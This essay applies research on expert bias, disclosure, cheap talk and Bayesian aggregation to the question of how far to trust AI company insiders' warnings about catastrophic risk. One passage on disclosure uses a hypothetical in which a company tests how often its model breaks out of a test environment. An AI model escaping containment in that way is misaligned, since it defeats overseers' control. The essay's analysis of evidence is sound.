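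The experts' scores also overlapped a great deal. In one case, prosecution experts gave scores from about 12 to 35 and defense experts from about 17 to 34. Knowing only which side had hired an expert would have helped a listener guess his score slightly better, but the guess would often have been wrong. The Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them* also notes that some experts showed no bias. Neither experience nor attitudes to sex offenders explained the difference, and the researchers couldn't find out what did. Experienced evaluators and novices each said the other group was most vulnerable to bias.

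The effect in real trials was larger than in the experiment. Real experts may spend weeks with the lawyers who hire them, and some choose their side in advance. Neal surveyed 206 forensic psychologists for *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* (2016) and found that those more strongly opposed to the death penalty were more willing to work for the defense in capital cases. So selection and payment probably both contribute to the effect, as they may at an AI company that hires people worried about AI risk and then gives them shares.

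Later experiments have had mixed results. In *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, Otzipka and Volbert (2026) asked 159 psychologists and psychology students to judge an ambiguous allegation of child abuse for the defense, the alleged victim's lawyer or the court. Those working for the defense rated the allegation's credibility at about 20 out of 100 on average, and those working for the alleged victim's lawyer rated it at about 27. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The defense's experts also put more emphasis on evidence against the allegation, a difference that was narrowly significant. The two results suggest a small effect that a study of this size could barely detect.

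Otzipka and Volbert also had half of their participants fill in a table comparing each piece of evidence with three rival explanations. Intelligence analysts use this method to guard against favoring one explanation, but it made no significant difference. Short tried telling participants about an expert witness's duty to be impartial, and that didn't help either, though only 38 people took part. An AI researcher who sincerely tries to ignore his shares may therefore not succeed.

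### Drug trials and their sponsors

In *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a Cochrane review last updated in 2017, Lundh and colleagues gathered 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other funding. Those papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. The review found a risk ratio of 1.27 for favorable results, which means that if 60 of every 100 independently funded studies found that a product worked, about 76 of every 100 industry-sponsored studies did.

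| Outcome | Risk ratio, industry compared with other funding | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favorable results on whether the product works | 1.27 | 1.17–1.37 | 25 |
| Favorable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64–2.93 | 4 |
| Favorable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19–1.51 | 29 |
| Conclusions that agree with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70–0.98 | 6 |

The evidence on harms is inconclusive because the interval includes large effects in either direction. In the last row, sponsored studies were about 17% less likely to have conclusions that matched their own results. This fits the pattern from the courtroom experiment, since researchers have more freedom in writing a conclusion than in counting how many patients recovered.

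The cancer drug figures that Goldman cited suggest a larger effect, with a ratio of about 1.5 for favorable or neutral conclusions. Bias in one area of medicine can therefore exceed the average.

The sponsored studies assigned patients to treatments as carefully as other studies did, and were better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who received which treatment. Cochrane's reviewers concluded that standard checks for flaws could not explain the difference in results. A company can choose a weak rival drug for comparison, or leave a disappointing trial unpublished, without making any mistake that these checks would catch. It can also test only its most promising drugs, which would produce more favorable results without bias. The risk ratios reflect all these causes, so they don't measure dishonesty.

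More recent figures show how the choice of statistic can make a sponsor's influence look larger. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 trials with at least some industry money. Results favored the sponsor in 92% of trials funded only by industry and 80% of those with mixed funding. The paper reports this difference as an odds ratio of 2.9, but the risk ratio is only about 1.15. Most trials in both groups favored the sponsor, perhaps because successful trials attract more citations.

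Experts can also favor a product they invented, even if no company pays them to. *Is There an Allegiance Effect for Assessment Instruments?* (2008) compared studies of three tools for predicting whether offenders will reoffend, including the Static-99. The correlation between prediction and outcome was 0.37 in studies by the tools' developers and 0.28 in studies by independent researchers. The developers may have used their own tools more skilfully, but the gap is a reason to consider AI safety researchers' attachment to their own theories as well as the shares they own.

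### Whether disclosure helps the listener

Cross-examination about an expert's fee can help only if jurors who know about a conflict of interest can correct for it. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) describes an experiment in which listeners estimated the value of the coins in a jar they could see only briefly from a distance. An adviser who had examined the jar closely gave each listener a figure. Some advisers earned more when the listener's estimate was accurate, and others when it was high. Only some listeners learned about their adviser's incentive.

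Listeners who knew that an adviser gained from high estimates generally didn't discount his advice enough. Advisers also exaggerated more when they had to disclose their incentive. They felt freer to exaggerate after giving a warning, and they had a reason to raise their figures if they expected listeners to discount them.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a jar holds $20. An adviser with a hidden incentive says it holds $24, and the listener believes him. When he has to disclose the incentive, he says $29. The listener takes off $3 for bias and settles on $26, so the disclosure has made her estimate worse.

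*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) looked further into both of the advisers' motives for exaggerating. Results were similar when people estimated house prices instead of coins. But other laboratories have found that disclosure helps, or that feedback, penalties and professional norms reduce the damage. In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) reply that the experiments with encouraging results often make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is deliberately lying. This criticism is reasonable because real experts seldom know they are biased, but Cain helped make the original finding and has a reputation to defend.

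Disclosure may do more good by deterring conflicts of interest before anyone gives advice. In later experiments, advisers who could turn down a conflict often did so when they knew they would have to reveal it. An AI company could ask safety staff to publish their shareholdings with each risk estimate, which might lead some to sell.

Anyone who read Hubinger's post in September could find out that he worked for Anthropic, and much of the coverage said so. The listeners in the coin experiments knew more about their advisers. They knew that the adviser wanted a high estimate, but they still corrected too little for it. Someone who knows only that Hubinger has a stake, and not which way it might bias him, may correct in the wrong direction.

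### The space shuttle

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, he wrote that estimates of the chance of losing a vehicle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher estimates and managers the lowest. He pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

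Feynman could check these figures against earlier rockets. Of nearly 2,900 flights, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. He thought 1 in 50 was more reasonable if the early flights of new designs were left out, and that special care might bring the risk below 1 in 100. NASA officials objected that those rockets had carried no crew, and wrote that for a crewed vehicle the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

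Feynman also described how officials had become used to warning signs. Hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the booster rockets on earlier flights. The erosion had reached only a third of the depth at which a seal failed in tests, so officials claimed a "safety factor of three". Feynman replied that the design allowed for no erosion. If a new bridge carries its expected load and a crack runs a third of the way through a beam, its design has failed, even though the bridge is still standing.

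The shuttle flew 135 times before NASA retired it in 2011, and NASA lost two vehicles, Challenger and Columbia, or about 1 in every 68 flights. If the true risk had been 1 in 100 on every flight, the chance of at least two losses would have been about 39%. If it had been 1 in 100,000, the chance would have been roughly one in a million.

This comparison is a little unfair to the managers, because Feynman collected the estimates after the Challenger explosion, which may have made the engineers more pessimistic. But the engineers' figure of 1 in 100 is also consistent with the later flights alone. The shuttle flew 110 more times, with a redesigned booster, and one of those flights ended in the loss of Columbia. The chance of losing at least one of them was about 67% if the risk per flight was 1 in 100, and about 0.1% if it was 1 in 100,000.

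The engineers didn't all agree, though. Feynman also collected estimates of the chance that the shuttle's main engines would cause a mission to fail:

| Source | Estimate |
|---|---|
| An independent engineer who advised NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall center | 1 in 300 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |

People with more to gain from trust in the engines gave lower estimates of the risk of engine failure. Rocketdyne's engineers presumably knew their engines very well, yet their estimate was about 33 times lower than that of Marshall's engineers. But the main engines caused neither of the two shuttle losses. If they had been likely to destroy 2 in 100 flights, as the independent engineer estimated, the chance of 135 flights without such a loss would have been under 7%. At 1 in 100, it would have been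 26%. The independent engineer, who had the least at stake, may therefore have been too pessimistic about the engines, and we can't tell from the flight record which of the other three estimates was best.

Feynman offered two explanations for the managers' confidence. They may have wanted to assure the government of NASA's success to keep its funding, or they may have sincerely believed their figure because they didn't talk enough to their own engineers. The second explanation resembles the complaint of AI company employees who told Axios that their executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were.

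### Applying these results to AI insiders

In all these fields, experts tended to favour conclusions that suited the people paying them, and did so more strongly where they had more freedom. An AI insider has the least freedom when he reports what a model did in a test, because records could contradict him. He has more when he judges whether the company's safety work is adequate, and the most when he estimates the chance of extinction. His access also helps him most with test results, so a listener has two reasons to trust him more about tests than about extinction.

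The size of the distortion is harder to estimate for AI researchers. Murrie's experts changed their scores for $400, a 15-minute talk and a hint of more work, whereas an AI researcher may have millions of dollars in shares and several years of friendships at stake, so his bias could be much larger. But a strong bias shared by everyone in industry should have produced a gap between industry and academia in the AI Impacts survey, and there was none. The NASA engineers and managers Feynman described also worked for the same agency, yet their estimates of the risk of losing a shuttle differed by a factor of 1,000, which is a reason not to treat everyone at Anthropic as a single witness.

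The shuttle managers were biased toward reassurance, as were the tobacco companies and other hazardous industries that denied the harm they caused. If AI companies follow this pattern, insiders' estimates of extinction risk are probably too low. But if insiders promote the power of AI the way drug companies promote their products, their estimates may be too high.

In the older cases, outsiders could tell in advance which answer would suit each expert. The prosecution wanted a high score, the manufacturer wanted its drug to work, and NASA's managers wanted to keep flying. In Murrie's study, a lawyer also told the experts what their side believed. Anthropic has no single preferred answer, so critics disagree about whether an insider's stake raises or lowers his estimate of extinction risk.

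For some narrower claims, it is obvious which answer serves the speaker's interests. A company benefits when people believe its safeguards held in a test, so a listener can treat that claim like a drug company's report on its own drug. An employee who says the safeguards failed is more like a Rocketdyne engineer who tells Feynman that the engines are worse than his employer admits.

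## How far an insider's warning should move a listener

A listener who knows which way a speaker is biased still has to decide how much to correct for it. For a warning about AI, she can work this out with Bayes' rule, a theorem about how evidence changes probabilities. She has to guess how often the speaker would give such a warning if the danger were real, and how often he would give it if it weren't.

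### One warning, three speakers

The numbers in this example are illustrative. A listener thinks the risk of an AI catastrophe in the next decade is either high, about 10%, or low, about 0.1%. She starts with a 5% credence that it is high, which is odds of 1 to 19.

An expert with no stake in the matter then warns her. She guesses that he would do so 80% of the time if the risk were high and 10% of the time if it were low. His warning is therefore eight times as probable if the risk is high, and eight is its likelihood ratio. In odds form, Bayes' rule is:

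odds after the warning = odds before the warning × likelihood ratio

Her odds that the risk is high rise from 1:19 to 8:19, which is a probability of 8/27, or about 30%. She can check this by counting. In 1,000 cases like this one, the risk would be high in 50, and the expert would warn her in 40 of those. It would be low in 950, and he would warn her in 95 of those. The risk is therefore high in 40 of the 135 cases in which he warns her.

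Now suppose the expert gains from alarm, perhaps because it makes his company's product sound powerful. He still warns 80% of the time if the risk is high, but he also warns 50% of the time if it is low. The likelihood ratio falls to 1.6, so the listener's odds become 1.6 to 19, which is about an 8% chance that the risk is high.

Suppose instead that the expert could lose his job for giving a warning. He speaks up only 30% of the time if the risk is high and 2% of the time if it is low. The likelihood ratio is 15, so the listener's odds that the risk is high become 15 to 19, a probability of about 44%.

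| Speaker | Warns if risk is high | Warns if risk is low | Likelihood ratio | Her credence after a warning | Her credence after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has no stake | 80% | 10% | 8 | 30% | 1% |
| Gains from alarm | 80% | 50% | 1.6 | 8% | 2% |
| Risks his job | 30% | 2% | 15 | 44% | 4% |
| Has one of the two motives, equally likely | 55% | 26% | 2.1 | 10% | 3% |

An expert who gains from alarm and an expert who risks his job by warning both have a conflict of interest. A listener should discount warnings from the first, but discounting warnings from the second would be a serious mistake. The second expert warns less often than a disinterested expert does, so his silence should barely reassure the listener. But his warning is stronger evidence than a disinterested expert's, because he hardly ever gives one when the risk is low.

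The last row of the table is probably closest to the position of someone reading about AI, who knows that insiders have a stake but not which way it biases them. The 55% in that row is the average of 80% and 30%, and the 26% is the average of 50% and 2%. Her credence ends at only 10%, well below the midpoint between 8% and 44%.

The listener's estimate ends so low because the warning is also evidence about the speaker's motive. In 1,000 cases, a speaker who gains from alarm would warn 515 times, and one who risks his job would warn 34 times. So after hearing a warning, she should be about 94% sure that the speaker gains from alarm. To end at the disinterested expert's 30%, she would have to be 96% sure beforehand that he was risking his job. Evidence that some insiders hold back, such as OpenAI's old exit agreements, is far too weak to make her that sure, so she needs evidence about this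 speaker and this claim.

### A hundred colleagues

If a hundred people who gain from alarm all warned a listener, and she treated their warnings as independent, she would multiply her odds by 1.6 a hundred times and end up surer than ten billion billion to one. That confidence would be absurd, because colleagues' warnings aren't independent in Goldman's sense.

Statisticians have a simple way to allow for this. Suppose *n* people each give a numerical estimate, their errors are equally large, and the correlation between any two people's errors is *r*, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. If each person's error has variance *v* (a measure of its typical size), the average of their estimates has an error with variance *v*(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. The average of *m* independent estimates has variance *v*/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent people the group is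 worth:

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

With a correlation of 0.3, ten colleagues count as 2.7 independent ones, a hundred count as 100/30.7, or about 3.3, and the 1,300 employees who signed July's statement would also count as about 3.3. No number of colleagues could count as more than 1/0.3, or about 3.33.

Clemen and Winkler's *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (1985) showed that a set of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones. It also found that dependence can greatly reduce precision and that the value of extra information can fall very quickly. A later paper on this result is titled *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* (1991). In the example, the hundred-and-first colleague adds less than a thousandth as much information as an independent witness would.

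Nobody has measured the correlation among AI company staff. If it were 0.05, a hundred of them would count as 17 independent people, and if it were 0.6, they would count as fewer than two. The correlation probably also differs by subject. Two testers who examined different models may make unrelated mistakes about what those models did but share a mistaken assumption about where AI is heading.

The formula applies to errors in numerical estimates, so it is only a rough approximation for warnings. If a hundred colleagues who gain from alarm count as about three people, the listener multiplies her odds by 1.6 a little over three times, which brings her probability to about 20%. Two disinterested experts with independent evidence would raise it to 77%.

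### Warnings that cost nothing

This section has so far assumed that the speaker's habits are fixed, but a speaker who expects listeners to discount his words may exaggerate more to compensate. Economists have studied this problem in cheap talk, which is their term for statements that a speaker can make without penalty and the listener can't verify. Most estimates of extinction risk nearly fit this description.

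Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, imagine a company that has a demanding job and an undemanding one to fill. It doesn't know how able Sally, an applicant, is. If she would be bored in the undemanding job with high ability and overwhelmed in the demanding one with low ability, she has no reason to lie, and the company can believe her. If she wants the demanding job whatever her ability, because it pays more, she will claim to be able either way. Her claim then has a likelihood ratio of one, so the company learns nothing from it.

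Most speakers fall between these extremes. They want the listener to be somewhat wrong, but not wildly wrong. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that such speakers can still convey information, but only roughly. In effect, they report which range the truth lies in, and they can convey more when their interests are closer to the listener's.

Suppose a danger can be anywhere from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely. An insider knows the value and wants the listener to believe it is 10 points higher. The listener can't correct for this by subtracting 10 from the insider's figure, because the insider would expect that and add 20. But the insider can credibly call the danger "moderate" if it is below 30 and "severe" if it is above. The listener then assumes the midpoint of the range, which is 15 for "moderate" and 65 for "severe".

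If the true value is 25, he wants her to believe 35. Saying "severe" would take her to 65, 30 points more than he wants. Saying "moderate" would leave her at 15, only 20 points less than he wants, so he does better by telling the truth. If he wanted to mislead her by 25 points or more, nothing he said could be informative. If he wanted to mislead her by only 2 points, he could credibly distinguish five levels of danger.

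A listener should pay little attention to the precision of a self-interested AI insider's risk estimate. If he says "25%", she may learn little more than that he thinks the danger is severe. But she shouldn't ignore him unless their interests are completely opposed, in which case MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* lecture notes show that talk is no more informative than noise. Insiders' and listeners' interests differ over share prices but aren't completely opposed, since both want to survive.

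The model requires the listener to know how far, and in which direction, the speaker would like to mislead her. In the AI dispute, she often doesn't know even the direction. Farrell and Rabin describe a more practical habit of starting with the literal meaning and then asking, "Why would she want me to think that?" They also note that people seem to lie less than game theory suggests they should, so a listener who assumed every insider was a ruthless strategist would probably be too suspicious.

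### What a company's silence reveals

When the facts are verifiable, a listener can learn more from a speaker's silence than from what he says. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) analyzed a salesman who can hide information about his product but can't lie about it, perhaps because of truth-in-advertising laws. If the buyer can tell when he is hiding something, she should assume it is very unfavorable, so his best response is to disclose everything.

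A company might test how often its model breaks out of a test environment and want outsiders to believe the figure is low. The result could be 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of trials, all equally likely. If the company says nothing, outsiders might first assume the average, 20%. But a company with a result of 0% or 10% would publish it to avoid that assumption, so silence must mean 20%, 30% or 40%, which average 30%. A company with 20% would then publish too. Outsiders who continue this reasoning conclude that a silent company got 40%.

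This conclusion depends on outsiders knowing that the company has a result. Suppose they think there is only an even chance that it ran the test. Silent companies then include all those that never ran it, plus those with results of 30% or 40%, and the average for the whole group is about 24%. Outsiders can't tell a silent company with a terrible result from one that has none. Milgrom acknowledged that his model takes verification to an extreme, because the buyer can check even the statement "I have reported everything I know."

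Outside reviewers can bring the real situation closer to that extreme. Readers know from METR, for instance, that Anthropic withheld evidence, but they shouldn't assume the worst about it. Milgrom's salesman has no reason to hide a fact except to protect the sale, whereas Anthropic's evidence could also help its competitors. It is also unclear which conclusion would be unfavorable to Anthropic, since faster progress might please investors and alarm regulators.

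A company can also choose which true facts to emphasize. In another version of Milgrom's model, the buyer has time for only a few facts, so the salesman gives her the most favorable ones. She should assume that everything he left out is no better than the worst thing he reported. Someone who reads five reassuring test results in a company's safety report should likewise ask how many tests the company ran.

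Gentzkow, Shapiro and Stone (2014), in *Media Bias in the Marketplace*, distinguish such filtering of facts from distortion, which includes false reports and needless omissions. They compare coverage of a 2003 battle in Samarra, Iraq. Fox News reported that American forces had killed "at least 54" Iraqis, and the New York Times wrote "as many as 54". The number is the same, but readers would form different impressions. Two insiders can similarly leave listeners with different impressions if one describes a risk as "above 10%" and the other, with the same uncertainty, calls it "non-zero".

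*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes cheap talk and verifiable disclosure as two ends of a continuum. A prediction on a podcast is close to cheap talk, and a test result that METR has checked is close to verifiable disclosure. Anthropic's securities filing falls between them, because a false statement in it could cost the company money.

### Speaking against one's own side

In 1985 the political scientist Randall Calvert found that, under certain reasonable conditions, a rational decision-maker using imperfect advice should favor sources biased towards the view she already holds. Myers (1998) explains in *When biased advice is a good thing* that a biased adviser's unexpected recommendation can alert her to a problem in a way that a neutral adviser's can't.

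A later model in *Learning and signalling by advisor selection* (Letterie and Swank, 1997) can be used to show how large the effect is. Suppose the net benefit of a project lies anywhere between −100 and 100, and only the adviser knows the figure. A neutral adviser says yes if it is above zero. Another adviser would personally gain 60 from the project, so he says yes unless the figure is below −60.

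| Adviser | Average benefit if he says yes | Average benefit if he says no | How often he says no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 50 | −50 | 50% |
| Gains 60 from the project | 20 | −80 | 20% |

A "no" from the adviser who gains from the project is stronger evidence against it than a "no" from the neutral adviser, and his "yes" is weaker evidence for it. But he says no only a fifth of the time, so the listener rarely gets the more informative answer. Letterie and Swank found that the best adviser overall is one whose leaning matches the decision-maker's.

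Nvidia's Jensen Huang would tell listeners much more by calling AI dangerous, against his commercial interest, than he does by calling the alarm excessive. Similarly, a campaigner for a halt to AI development would tell them more than usual by calling a frightening incident trivial. A safety researcher at an AI company is harder to classify, because alarm can help his profession while hurting his employer.

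Voters seem to follow this logic with newspapers. *Media Bias and Influence* (Knight and Chiang, 2008) found that a left-leaning paper's endorsement of a Democrat influenced voters less than an endorsement from a neutral or right-leaning paper, and the pattern was similar for Republicans. This is more encouraging than the coin-jar experiments, but regular readers have years to learn a newspaper's leaning, and few people have followed an AI researcher for that long.

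Calvert's result doesn't mean that readers should consult only their own side. Gentzkow and colleagues point out that when people start from different beliefs, at least some of them are making systematic mistakes, so a source that seems right to them may not inform them well. A reader who thinks AI is safe will learn a lot if her favorite skeptic becomes frightened, but if he shares her mistake, that may never happen, however strong the evidence is.

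### Combining two estimates

Often the listener has to reconcile numbers rather than interpret a warning. Suppose an insider puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% and an outsider puts it at 3%. Their simple average is 14%. If the outsider had said 0.001%, the average would still be about 12.5%, so his extreme confidence would barely have changed the result.

She can avoid this by averaging log-odds, the logarithms of the odds. This suits Bayes' rule, because multiplying odds by a likelihood ratio is the same as adding to their logarithm. The steps, using natural logarithms, are:

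1. Turn each probability into odds. The insider's 25% becomes 1/3, and the outsider's 3% becomes 3/97.
2. Take logarithms, which are about −1.10 and −3.48.
3. Average them. With equal weights the result is −2.29.
4. Turn the result back into odds, about 0.10, and then into a probability, about 9%.

If she gives the insider a quarter of the weight and the outsider three quarters, the average is −2.88 and the probability is about 5%. One weakness of this method is that a single answer of 0% makes the result 0%, whatever the other answers are.

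The weight a listener gives each person depends on what he knows as well as on his stake. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) analyzes a leader who can consult a well-informed but biased adviser, a less informed one who shares her aims, or both. As the informed adviser's bias grows, the leader eventually replaces him. A listener can instead reduce an insider's weight gradually. But if she knew that he always stated double the odds he believed, she could halve them and give him full weight.

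Averaging people's estimates is reasonable when they rely on much the same evidence, but too cautious when they don't. Suppose two experts both started at 5%, looked at separate evidence and each arrived at 25%. Averaging gives 25%, but each found evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 6.3, so someone who had both sets of evidence would reach 68%. Most real cases lie in between. *Combining Overlapping Information* deals with experts whose opinions are dependent because they share some information, and *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources* develops a formal model for merging experts' forecasts that allows for such dependence.

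### Guesses, different events and small probabilities

The arithmetic is exact, but the inputs are guesses. If the disinterested expert raised false alarms 20% of the time instead of 10%, his warning would move the listener's estimate to 17% instead of 30%. If he raised them 5% of the time, it would move to 46%. Her starting estimate matters just as much. The warning that moves her from 5% to 30% would move someone who started at 1% to about 7%, and someone who started at 30% to 77%.

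Research on other fields gives only loose guidance. Cochrane's reviewers found that favorable results were 1.27 times as common in sponsored studies as in others. If a stake in AI increased an expert's false alarms by the same ratio, his warning would still raise the listener's estimate to 25%. In the example, the speaker who gains from alarm raises five times as many false alarms as the disinterested expert. That may be too harsh, unless the larger stakes in AI produce a much larger bias.

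Two estimates can also refer to different events. If half of Amodei's 25% covers outcomes that most people would survive, his figure for extinction is 12.5%, and the equally weighted combination with the outsider's 3% falls from 9% to 6%. Differences in time frame matter even more. A 5% risk spread evenly over a century is about 0.5% per decade, so it can't be compared directly with Hubinger's "above 10%" for the next ten years.

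A listener who discounts a warning heavily may still have reason to act. Suppose failing brakes would cost a driver $20,000 on average. A $100 inspection is worth paying for if the chance that her brakes are failing is above 0.5%, and a $4,000 repair is worth paying for if it is above 20%. If she starts at 5%, she should pay for the inspection and refuse the repair. If a mechanic who profits from repairs raises her estimate to 8%, both decisions should stay the same. If a disinterested mechanic raises it to 30% instead, she should accept the repair.

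For AI, a listener with an 8% credence that the risk is high should still put the chance of catastrophe within the decade at about 0.9%, up from 0.6% before the warning. Either figure could justify cheap precautions, but neither is reliable, because most of the 0.9% comes from her initial 5% credence, which was also a guess.
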